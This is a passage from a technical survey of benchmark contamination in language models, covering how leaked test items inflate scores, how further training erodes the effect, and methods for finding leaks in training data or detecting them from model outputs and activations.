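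When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.04%, as low as in models that had never seen the test. The models had memorised particular texts rather than learned to solve the problems. But the models that had never seen the test solved almost nothing either, so the experiment does not show how a leak would affect a model that could already solve many of the problems.

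A single copy did affect the loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the reference solutions token by token. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the formula

L(C) = E + C₀ · C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation used in training, and C₀ and α are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. For clean training E was 3.594, and almost every model with even one copy of the test had a lower loss than that. In this sense, one copy was worth more than any amount of clean training.

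That comparison is less dramatic than it sounds. A loss of 3.594 corresponds to an average probability of under 3% for each correct token, and the estimate comes from five small models trained on one kind of text. The comparison also concerns loss rather than accuracy, and the models with one copy still could not solve the problems.

Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models for up to 16 times as long on new text, while keeping the number of copies of the test the same. This reduced the loss on the test for models with few copies but increased it for models with many, because their copies became a smaller part of the training data. The dividing line was 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and 1 copy for the 93-million-parameter model.

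Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training set had a similar effect. It lowered the test loss for models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set and raised it for models trained on more. On problems with changed numbers, it lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases. So the heavily contaminated models got better at new problems, but their test results got worse because they forgot some of the old solutions.

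**Temperature.** A model chooses each token from a list of probabilities. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, and higher temperatures make the choice more random. Accuracy hardly changed up to a temperature of 0.56, but by temperature 1 it had fallen by a factor of about 2 in models trained on 10 copies or fewer, and by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated ones.

Models are less likely to reproduce a long memorised solution than a short one, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it will reproduce 100 tokens 37% of the time but 400 tokens only 2% of the time. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400.

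In practice the chance of an error changes along the way, since each correct token helps the model predict the next. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at token t usually followed E + A·t^(−α), with constants fitted separately for each model. This E is the part of the loss that never goes away, however far the model has got. Adding up the losses gives the probability of reproducing a solution of T tokens:

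P(T) ≈ exp( −E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α) ).

If E is clearly above zero, P falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is below 1, P still approaches zero, but more slowly. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, P levels off at exp(−A/(α − 1)), so the model can recite even very long solutions.

The formula describes only word-for-word recitation of the solution. A model could also exploit a leak by memorising just the final answer. It would then need to recall only a few tokens, so the length of the solution would offer no protection.

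### How training on other text wears a leak away

Bordt and colleagues trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on web text and inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, different questions with different numbers of copies. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training data for comparison. With the copies scattered at random and 20 training tokens per parameter, accuracy was:

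| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

The effect shrank when the models trained for longer. Twelve copies raised the smallest model's accuracy by 18 points when it trained on 40 tokens per parameter, but made no detectable difference when it trained on 300.

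To study forgetting directly, the researchers inserted all the copies during one early stretch and then continued with clean text. After another 100 tokens per parameter, the smallest model was no more accurate on questions it had seen 144 times than on unseen ones. Part of the effect remained when the continued training repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the main experiment and also found that the effect grew with repetition and faded with further training.

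Bordt and colleagues then added four copies of each of four benchmarks to OLMo-7B's training data, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, and the difference was no longer significant on two of the four benchmarks.

One cause of forgetting may be weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, each step multiplies the contribution of earlier updates by 1 − γλ. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, only about 5% of an update remains after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues used published settings, and assumed a typical λ for Llama 3, to estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

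This estimate is indirect, because an early update also influences all the later ones. But in the paper's experiments with the smallest model, forgetting was always faster than weight decay alone would predict.

### The contamination paradox

A few copies of a test can therefore add 15 points to a score, while 144 copies can have no detectable effect. Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Contamination Paradox*, proposed that how much of a test a model memorises depends on its capacity, meaning its number of parameters, and its incentive, meaning how much memorising the test would reduce its training loss. Memorising test items lowers the average loss noticeably if they make up 1% of the training text, but hardly at all if they make up 0.001%. The researchers call the test's share of the training text the dose.

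The idea explains much of the evidence. Larger models have more capacity and gain more from a leak. Extra copies increase the leaked text's share of the training data, and extra clean text reduces it. When Bordt and colleagues went from 40 to 300 tokens per parameter, the 12 copies' share of the data fell by a factor of 7.5 and their effect disappeared.

Timing also matters, even when dose and model size are fixed. In Kocyigit and colleagues' experiments, 100 copies inserted early pushed the larger model's German-to-English score to about 70, and further training brought it down to about 40. The same copies inserted late produced a lower peak but a higher final score, 47.6. Copies spread throughout training left the largest inflation. Bordt and colleagues also found the strongest effect for questions that recurred at regular intervals.

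Fine-tuning on test items after pretraining can raise scores a great deal, which is harder for the theory to explain. One copy of MATH in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens makes up about one ten-millionth of it, and under the theory so small a share should have no effect, whenever the model sees it. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) measured the gap between scores on the original questions and on paraphrases, and compared it with the gap in a clean model. Fine-tuning on the test set widened the gap by 0.187 on average, and by 0.226 with a higher learning rate. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's legitimate training set changed it by −0.012. The effect of the test items varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.146.

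The theory fits this result if the dose is the share of test items within a stage of training rather than in all the data. But it then needs a separate explanation of how later stages affect the memory. In reasoning models, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that scores inflated by fine-tuning on benchmark items stayed inflated after further training with rewards.

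Later training can bring back an effect that seemed to have disappeared. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining four models (0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters) on 25 billion tokens. They put five copies of GSM8K and the programming test MBPP into the first 2 billion tokens. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. The researchers then gave both groups identical post-training without any test items, and a gap of 2 to 4 points opened in almost every comparison.

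After fine-tuning on worked answers, the gap appeared only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, a smaller gap also appeared on related tests that had not leaked, so some of the benefit was probably real.

The gaps are small. With GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the Hoeffding margin on a single score is about 3.7 points, and the researchers did not repeat the training runs to measure chance variation. The main evidence is that nearly all the gaps were in the same direction. If the effect is real, a model that scores no higher on leaked items after pretraining may still remember them.

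The effect of a leak is therefore most likely to fade when a small model saw the leaked text once, early in training, and then trained on a lot of new text. Copies of a popular benchmark are more likely to be scattered across a web crawl, and that pattern left the strongest effect. Leaks in mid-training and post-training data are also less likely to fade, because little new text follows them.

The largest models may also need a larger share of their training to forget. OLMo-7B needed about six times as many tokens to forget as a version with one sixth of the parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, or 37 per parameter. Bordt and colleagues' smallest model needed 100 tokens of clean text per parameter to forget 144 copies.

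### Estimating the clean score

The inflation depends on so many conditions that a developer cannot look it up for a new model. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, suggest measuring it by adding a few test items to the training data at known rates. The developer can then see how the model performs on items it was trained on and use that to correct its score.

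One experiment compared two models with 8 billion parameters. Both were trained on the same 500 billion tokens, but one had also seen test items between 1 and 256 times. The other model's results showed how many of those items a model would get right without having seen them.

One correction gives less weight to items the model has probably memorised. This works well if leaks are unrelated to difficulty, but fails if the hard items leaked, as in the example at the start of this section. Another method also predicts how the model would have done on each item without the leak:

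estimated clean score = (1/n) Σ [ pᵢqᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)yᵢ ].

Here pᵢ is the probability that item i leaked, qᵢ is the probability that a clean model would get it right, and yᵢ is 1 if the tested model got it right and 0 otherwise. A correct answer to an item with p = 0.8 and q = 0.3 counts as 0.24 + 0.20, or 0.44, instead of 1.

Ten inserted examples were enough to calibrate simple estimates of p, but estimating q took much more data. The estimates of p worked better for items that had leaked more often. On MMLU, they separated items with 64 or 256 copies from clean ones almost perfectly, but did little better than chance on items with a single copy. Single-copy leaks also usually matter least. In Bordt and colleagues' preliminary experiments, one copy often changed accuracy by only a point or two.

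## Searching the training data for test items and their paraphrases

A developer who still has the training data can search it for leaked items instead of inferring a leak from the model's behaviour. The simplest search looks for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, that a test item and a training text have in common. It has four steps:

1. Convert both texts to lower case and strip the punctuation, so that formatting doesn't hide a match.
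2. Cut the test item into all its runs of n words. An item of L words has L − n + 1 of them.
3. Look up each run in the training data.
4. Flag the item if enough of it matches.

The question "A train covers 180 kilometres in 3 hours. What is its average speed?" has 13 words. If a web page in the training data reads "A train covers 180 kilometres in 3 hours. Find its speed in metres per second.", the two texts share their first eight words. A search for matching runs of 13 words (n = 13) finds nothing, because the question's only run is its whole text. With n = 8, the question has six runs, and one of them matches. A rule that flags any match would then flag the question. A rule that requires half of the item to match would flag it if the rule counts matching words (8 of 13, or 62%), but not if it counts matching runs (1 of 6, or 17%).

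For GPT-3 (2020), Brown and colleagues tried to delete text that overlapped with the benchmarks before training, but some remained. So they also made a "clean" version of each benchmark by dropping every item that shared an n-gram with the training data, generally using n = 13. If an item was shorter than that, they looked for the whole item.

Requiring a longer run of matching words reduces coincidental matches but misses more partial copies. Jiang and colleagues point out that an 8-gram search is also impractical for items with fewer than eight words. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, give an example of a coincidental match from MMLU. Two algebra questions each ask whether a pair of statements is true, and both offer the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". Counting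 the option letters, this is an identical run of 12 words, so a 10-gram search would match the two questions even though they are about different theorems.

### How the threshold changes the verdict

Developers have used very different rules. GPT-4's developers looked for three random 50-character strings from each item, while PaLM's flagged an item if more than 70% of its 8-grams matched. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, tested which rules find the leaks that help a model. They searched the training data of four Llama 1 models and three Pythia models for items from 13 benchmarks. For each rule they calculated an estimated performance gain:

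EPG = score on the whole benchmark − score on the items marked clean.

The EPG is the same quantity as c(m − a) in the previous section. For each model and benchmark, the researchers chose the threshold with the highest ratio of EPG to its standard error, σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the item scores and N is the number of clean items. If two thresholds give the same EPG, this method picks the one that flags fewer items.

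The length of the run made a large difference. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, searching for runs of 10 tokens found matches for 33.8% of the items, and searching for runs of 8 found matches for 67.9%. The EPG for the largest Llama model was also higher with the shorter runs, so the search for longer runs had apparently missed leaks that helped the model. Searches that ignored runs occurring only once in the training data also missed such leaks. Allowing a few mismatched tokens within a run made almost no difference.

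The best rule overall counted only the longest matching stretch, as a share of the item. Rules that add up every match can give a high score to an item made of stock phrases from unrelated pages, such as "to make every square inch of the" in a mathematics problem. The longest-match rule gave a significant EPG in 54 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other three rules. Only this rule gave a significant EPG on GSM8K, MATH and the programming test MBPP. For the largest Llama model, the best rule for each benchmark gave an EPG of about 18 points on the programming test HumanEval and 25 on the reasoning collection Big Bench Hard.

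Contamination probably doesn't explain all of these gains, because the flagged items may have been easier to begin with. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational and that a search over unsuitable rules could select easy items.

The method also cannot distinguish a false match from a real leak that did not improve the model's score. At the most lenient settings, up to about 90% of the items in GSM8K, MATH or MBPP had a match in Pythia's training data, yet the Pythia models showed no significant gain on these tests. The models may have been too weak to benefit.

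### Reworded items

Rewording an item can defeat any of these rules. A GSM8K problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and Yang and colleagues' reworded version begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". The full versions have the same numbers and answer but share no run of more than four words.

Yang and colleagues reworded whole test sets and fine-tuned models on them:

| Benchmark | Model | Original score | After training on reworded items |
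|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval. A Chinese translation of the MMLU questions and options also worked, raising the same Llama model to 80.9%.

This experiment shows a possible case rather than a typical one. The reworded items evaded detection by design, because a language model rewrote each one until a detector no longer recognised it. The tested models also trained on little besides these reworded items, with 16 passes over the MMLU ones. The researchers then tested them on the original versions of the same items, so the scores don't show whether the models had become better at new questions.

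Reworded test items can enter training data by accident. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026) describes the training of Soofi S, a model from a German research consortium. One of its training datasets, QA-base, was supposed to contain paraphrases of the training sets of 25 benchmarks. In a July 2026 revision, the developers disclosed that the dataset also contained English and German paraphrases of test items from GPQA, including its GPQA-Diamond subset.

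GPQA has no training set, but its whole test set carries the default label "train" on Hugging Face. The program that built QA-base selected data by label, so it included the test items. The developers monitored benchmark scores during training and saw nothing unusual. GPQA-Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of 11 points, while HumanEval rose by 18 and the science and technology part of MMLU by 9. Without a model trained without these items for comparison, we can't tell how much of the 11-point gain came from the leak. People outside the project found the items by reading the published dataset.

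The developers withdrew their GPQA scores and recalculated the averages for every model in their comparison. They found that the same mistake had affected TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks, which they had not used for evaluation. They now check each dataset against a list based on its original publication, which addresses the cause. They also search the final training mixture for n-gram overlap with their tests, but this could miss paraphrases like these.

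### Embedding search

To find paraphrases, researchers compare texts by meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar content. The search then ranks training texts by their cosine similarity to the test item:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

For the short vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 0.96. Real embeddings have far more numbers, but the calculation is the same.

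High similarity alone doesn't show that two texts are duplicates. Two different questions about American history can be as similar as a question and its paraphrase. Yang and colleagues therefore used the ranking only to find candidates, then asked GPT-4 whether each one was a reworded version of the test item. They found that 8% to 18% of HumanEval overlapped with items in the public collections RedPajama and StarCoder-Data. They also found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval in CodeAlpaca, a dataset generated by GPT-3.5. A developer can therefore acquire test items through another model's output without copying the test.

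In a small pilot, Singh and colleagues used embeddings to search by meaning, but the search missed too many known matches. They also warned that this kind of search makes it harder to tell leaked questions from texts that legitimately teach the same facts.

### Soft contamination in Olmo 3

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) carried out a much larger search in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They call training on semantic duplicates of test items "soft contamination". They count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even if the two tell different stories.

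The researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, which the model's developers publish. They embedded a 1% random sample of the pretraining data and all the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. For MBPP and the competitive programming benchmark CodeForces, they took 100 candidates per test item from each of five datasets, either the closest texts or a random sample of the closest 0.1%. Gemini 3 Flash classified whether each candidate duplicated the test item, and a stronger Gemini model rechecked the candidates it marked as duplicates. For the other two benchmarks, the researchers inspected the closest matches.

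| Benchmark | Task | Items with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 100%, semantic |
| CodeForces | Competitive programming | 75.9%, semantic |
| ZebraLogic | Logic grid puzzles | At least 49.5%, exact |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries | None found |

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, gave 77.5% for CodeForces.

The ZebraLogic duplicates were in the data for reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training. Olmo 3's score on the benchmark rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think the leak probably caused the increase, though they did not train a model without the duplicates to check. Olmo's developers have since fixed the error.

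Finding no MuSR duplicates is weaker evidence because the search covered so little of the pretraining data. If 10 copies of a text were scattered through that data, a 1% sample would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one.

The CodeForces figure depends heavily on the judge. Spiesberger and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with their own on 190 pairs. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs they considered exact or equivalent, but missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates. The researchers conclude that their figures are lower bounds.

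A test item counts as contaminated if even one of its candidates is a duplicate, so a small error rate per pair can wrongly flag many items. If the judge wrongly accepted a random 1.4% of pairs, 76% of items would have at least one false duplicate among 100 candidates. The second check should have removed many such errors. The share of accepted pairs also rose steeply with cosine similarity, from near zero to between 60% and 85% for pairs above 0.8, which random errors would not explain. Still, the share of items whose single closest match was a duplicate is a safer figure. It was 28.4% for CodeForces and about 90% for MBPP.

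Many of the duplicates are not copies of a test. MBPP asks for basic programs that programmers have written many times, such as one that calculates the volume of a sphere. The judge compared only the tasks, so it accepted a sphere function in C-style code that gives the wrong volume because it multiplies by 4/3, which C rounds down to 1.

Among the CodeForces pairs, 63% had different problem statements that the same algorithm could solve. The MBPP pairs include similar cases. In one, the test item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a binary string, and its duplicate asks for the largest sum of any consecutive numbers in a list. The problems are equivalent if each 0 becomes +1 and each 1 becomes −1, but a solver still has to notice this. If the benchmark is meant to test that step, knowing how to solve the second problem does not provide the whole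 answer to the first.

Standard filters removed few of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several, including GPT-3's 13-gram rule and the published procedures for Olmo 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs, and all of them together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. These figures may slightly understate how well the filters work, since Olmo's developers had already filtered the corpus and could have removed the easiest matches.

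Most developers still rely on matching text. In the releases the researchers surveyed, the disclosed n-gram lengths ranged from 10 for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. Only Gemini 2.5's report mentioned a filter based on meaning, and it gave no details.

### Gains on items the model had not seen

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on duplicates of one half and tested it on the original items from both. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers for training. In this table, the first number in each pair is the accuracy on the half with duplicates in the training data ("seen") and the second is the accuracy on the other half ("unseen"):

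| Training data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 66.0% overall | 36.9% overall | 46.4% overall |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9% / 87.3% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.8% / 86.2% | 39.2% / 36.2% | 55.1% / 53.6% |
| Similar text, not duplicates | 65.3–68.6% overall | 22.9% overall | 48.8% overall |

The semantic duplicates in the MuSR column are new stories written from the same underlying logic. Those in the ZebraLogic column are paraphrases.

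On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so the model must have learned something that applied to other murder mysteries from the same generator, rather than simply memorising answers. Two other sets of duplicates, with parts of the underlying logic changed, produced almost the same scores.

Some of this gain probably came from the worked answers. Opus 4.5, which wrote them, scores 91.6% on MuSR. When GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%, wrote the answers instead, Olmo reached only about 82%. In both cases Olmo ended up a few points below its teacher, which suggests that it was learning the teacher's method for solving these puzzles.

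The results on the other two benchmarks support the thesis less well. Training on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles had little or no effect. Shuffling the clues, replacing the categories and paraphrasing the result lowered accuracy to about 28% on both halves. In an intermediate version titled *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the combined changes moved the training puzzles too far from the test. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen items by 7 points, but each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

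Similar but non-duplicate text did not help much on any benchmark, and it lowered accuracy on ZebraLogic by 14 points. The researchers take this as evidence that sharing a topic with the test is not enough to improve accuracy. For MuSR, though, the closest text in the corpus had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of closely related stories.

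Spiesberger and colleagues call the improvement shallow generalisation, meaning that it extends to other items in the benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence that it doesn't extend to related benchmarks is the weaker part. The comparison test for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, where Olmo's accuracy stayed between 27.7% and 29.8% after training on duplicates. But Olmo scored only 28.3% before that training, and guessing would score about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show any improvement.

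ZebraLogic's comparison test was ARC-Challenge, which contains science questions and is largely unrelated to logic puzzles. MBPP and HumanEval were the most similar pair, since both test the ability to write short Python programs. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. The researchers suggest that their varied, high-quality duplicates taught the model something more general.

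### A more realistic dose

Training a model on little besides duplicates is unrealistic, so the researchers also estimated how common duplicates are. For MBPP, about 40% of the texts they sampled from the closest 0.1% were semantic duplicates. That works out to about 4 duplicates per 10,000 texts for each test item.

They then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary post-training examples. In a second version, they replaced 500 of these with semantic duplicates of half of MuSR, four for each of 125 items. In a third, they used exact duplicates. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen half was:

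| Model | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates in the training data raised accuracy by 13 to 17 points on the half of the test items they duplicated, and by 10 to 11 points on the items with no duplicate.

These results replace a weaker experiment in the February version, which reported Olmo's gain on unseen items as 5.6 points in the text but 4.4 in the table. In that experiment, Qwen3 scored lower on unseen items after contaminated training (52.0%) than after clean training (53.6%), and the researchers described its results as noisy. The newer results are more consistent across models, but Olmo's gain appeared only with long training. After five passes, it scored 56.5% with semantic duplicates and 57.4% without. The p-values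 for the ten-pass gains on unseen items are all below 0.05, but they come from comparing scores question by question, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

The amount of duplication in the experiment is also realistic only in a limited sense. It is based on MBPP, whose simple tasks have many natural duplicates, whereas the researchers found none for MuSR and the CodeForces search found only a few per problem. Each MuSR item had just four duplicates in the experiment, but together they made up 5% of the fine-tuning data. The experiment shows that this amount can raise scores on unseen items, but training data may contain far fewer duplicates of a typical benchmark's items.

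Even so, the result weakens the common safeguard of keeping half of a benchmark private and treating the score on that half as clean. If both halves come from the same generator, duplicates of the public half in the training data can raise the score on the private half. Linzen raised the same problem with random splits, but here the examples that act as the training set are scattered through a large corpus, and nobody chose to include them.

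### Open corpora and closed ones

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders can run these searches for only a few models. Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed corpora to contain more semantic duplicates than Olmo's does, because they are larger and because developers now often use language models to rephrase training text. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. Larger corpora also contain more unrelated text, so the number of duplicates could rise while their share of the data falls.

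Developers could search their own training data. Embedding the 260 gigabytes took Spiesberger and colleagues about two days on eight H100 GPUs, or 384 GPU-hours. Most of that text came from the 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data, so embedding all of it would take roughly 38,000 GPU-hours, not counting the judge. For comparison, training Soofi S took about 253,000 GPU-hours on newer GPUs.

Publishing the data also puts the developer at a disadvantage. Outsiders found the GPQA items in Soofi's data and the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo's because both teams had made their datasets public. A closed model with the same leaks would have kept its scores. Spiesberger and colleagues warn that treating Olmo as unusually contaminated would be unfair and would give other developers a reason to keep their data secret.

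## Detecting contamination from the model's own output

People who cannot search a model's training data have to look for contamination by testing the model itself. Anyone who can use the model can ask it to recite a benchmark. Other tests require the probability that the model assigns to a text the tester supplies, which many commercial services do not return, and a few require the model's weights.

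### Likelihood tests

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. The simplest version uses the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text. Training makes the training texts more probable, so a high value may mean that the text was in the training data, or just that it is easy to predict. A plain sentence about the weather will usually score higher than a line of organic chemistry, whether or not either was in the training data.

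Min-K% Prob, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks only at the most surprising tokens:

1. Run the text through the model and record the probability it gives to each token, given the tokens before it.
2. Keep the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities.
3. Average the logarithms of those probabilities.
4. If the average is above a chosen threshold, conclude that the model has seen the text.

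The method assumes that an unseen text will contain a few words to which the model assigns low probability, and that training on a text raises the probability of most such words. With k = 20, the score for a ten-token text is the average log probability of its two least likely tokens. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02, the score is about −4.3. If training has raised them to 0.2 and 0.3, it is about −1.4. The method fails when an unseen text has no low-probability words, or when one training pass over a text has hardly changed its probabilities.

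Such tests are usually measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reviews the evidence. Duan and colleagues (2024) tried several likelihood tests on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, comparing texts from the Pile's training and test portions, and the results were barely better than guessing. Their explanation was that the models were trained on a very large corpus only about once, so each text left a weak trace, and that the corpus contained near-duplicates of many "unseen" texts, so the line between seen and unseen was unclear.

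Studies that reported better results often used a flawed comparison. In WikiMIA, a common test set for these methods, the seen texts are Wikipedia articles from before a model's training cutoff and the unseen texts are from after it, so the two groups differ in topic and vocabulary. Das and colleagues showed that a classifier could separate such groups without using the model. When Braun repeated the check on WikiMIA, such a classifier was right about 86% of the time. A high AUC on this data may show only that the method can distinguish older articles from newer ones.

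A fairer test uses models whose makers added some benchmark items to the training data and held back others from the same benchmark. Braun reprints results that Liu and colleagues obtained on one such set of models:

| Method | AUC on PubMedQA (1 copy in training) | AUC on CommonsenseQA (2 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| Min-K% Prob | 47.5% | 49.6% |
| Comparison with slightly altered texts | 53.0% | 50.0% |
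| Log-likelihood relative to compressed file size | 46.1% | 48.8% |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 54.0% | 51.9% |

A signal too weak to detect in one item may still show up across a whole benchmark. Suppose a method picks the text the model was trained on out of a pair 52% of the time. Over 100 pairs it should get 52 right, but the standard error is 5, so the result is indistinguishable from guessing. Over 10,000 pairs it should get 5,200 right with a standard error of 50, four standard errors above chance. Maini and colleagues used this idea to test entire datasets. Few benchmarks have 10,000 items, though, and adding pairs also makes any difference in style between the two groups easier to mistake for contamination.

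Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, describe a test called CoDeC that also works on whole datasets but needs no second set of texts. It measures the average log-likelihood of an item twice, first alone and then with another item from the same dataset placed in front of it. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra item usually helps by showing the style and format. If the model already knows the dataset, the extra item adds little and may disrupt its recall. The contamination score is the share of items whose log-likelihood falls:

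score = (1/N) Σ 1[Δ(x) < 0],

where Δ(x) is the log-likelihood with the extra item minus the log-likelihood without it, and the bracket counts as 1 when the condition holds.

Across 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% Prob. These figures are for ranking whole datasets, which is easier than ranking single texts. The unseen datasets also appeared after the models' training cutoffs, so Braun's objection to WikiMIA applies too. Zawalski and colleagues avoided that problem in a second experiment, in which fine-tuning models on a dataset raised that dataset's score above 90%.

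However, fine-tuning a Pythia model on MMLU also produced high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it had not seen. CoDeC therefore detects familiarity with a kind of item, and it might well flag a model trained only on a benchmark's legitimate training set. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not prove the dataset was in the training data. They also warn that a score near 50% means little for a very varied dataset, especially if other models score about the same.

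### The ordering test

Oren and colleagues (2023) found a way to avoid choosing a comparison set. A benchmark is usually a file with its items in a fixed order, and for many benchmarks that order is arbitrary. A model that has never seen the file should have no reason to prefer it. The test has three steps:

1. Join the items in their published order and measure the log-likelihood of the whole text.
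2. Shuffle the items many times and measure the log-likelihood of each shuffled version.
3. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles).

The published order and 99 shuffles make 100 orders. If the model favors none of them, each is equally likely to rank first, so the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. If it does rank first, p = 0.01. This calculation requires no assumptions about how the model works or how hard the items are. The p-value cannot fall below 0.01 with 99 shuffles, so a smaller one requires more shuffles.

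The test assumes that the order of the benchmark's questions is arbitrary. If a benchmark groups its questions by subject, one question about volcanoes makes the next more predictable, and even a clean model will assign a higher probability to the published order. Shuffling only within each subject would solve this. A tester who checks 100 clean models should also expect one to reach p = 0.01 by chance.

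The test misses contamination that carries no information about the order. The log-likelihood of a sequence is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its items, each given the items before it:

log P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

If a model has memorised every item, but each from a different web page, each term in the sum goes up by about the same amount in every order, so the published order gains no advantage. The same happens if the developer shuffled the file before training. The test can also miss a paraphrased benchmark, because the model learned the order of the paraphrases and the test measures the original wording. A significant result shows that the model was trained on the file, but not how much this raised its score.

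### Reading the model's activations

A tester with access to the weights can examine a model's activations, the numbers it calculates at each layer as it processes a text. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on these numbers. If a probe can tell benchmark items from items the model has not seen, the activations may reflect memorization. But a probe will use any difference between the two groups, including length, topic and punctuation.

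Braun designed a procedure to rule out such differences:

1. Collect the suspect benchmark items and twice as many reference items that the model has not seen. Someone who read only the texts should be unable to tell which group an item came from.
2. Record the activations at every layer just before the model would give its answer.
3. At each layer, train a probe to separate the suspect items from half of the reference items.
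4. Divide the other half of the reference items into two groups that differ in a surface feature, and train probes to separate those. The model has seen neither group, so this gives a baseline for surface differences.
5. Test whether the first set of probes gains more accuracy in the deeper layers than the baseline does, using randomly reassigned labels to see how large a gain chance would produce.

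The probe stops before the answer because contamination makes a model better at answering, and a probe given the answer could detect this competence rather than memory. The method focuses on deeper layers because simply subtracting the accuracy of a control classifier, which uses only surface features, made the result depend on how many features the control had. In simulations with no contamination, that version raised a false alarm 3% of the time with a small control and 99% of the time with a large one.

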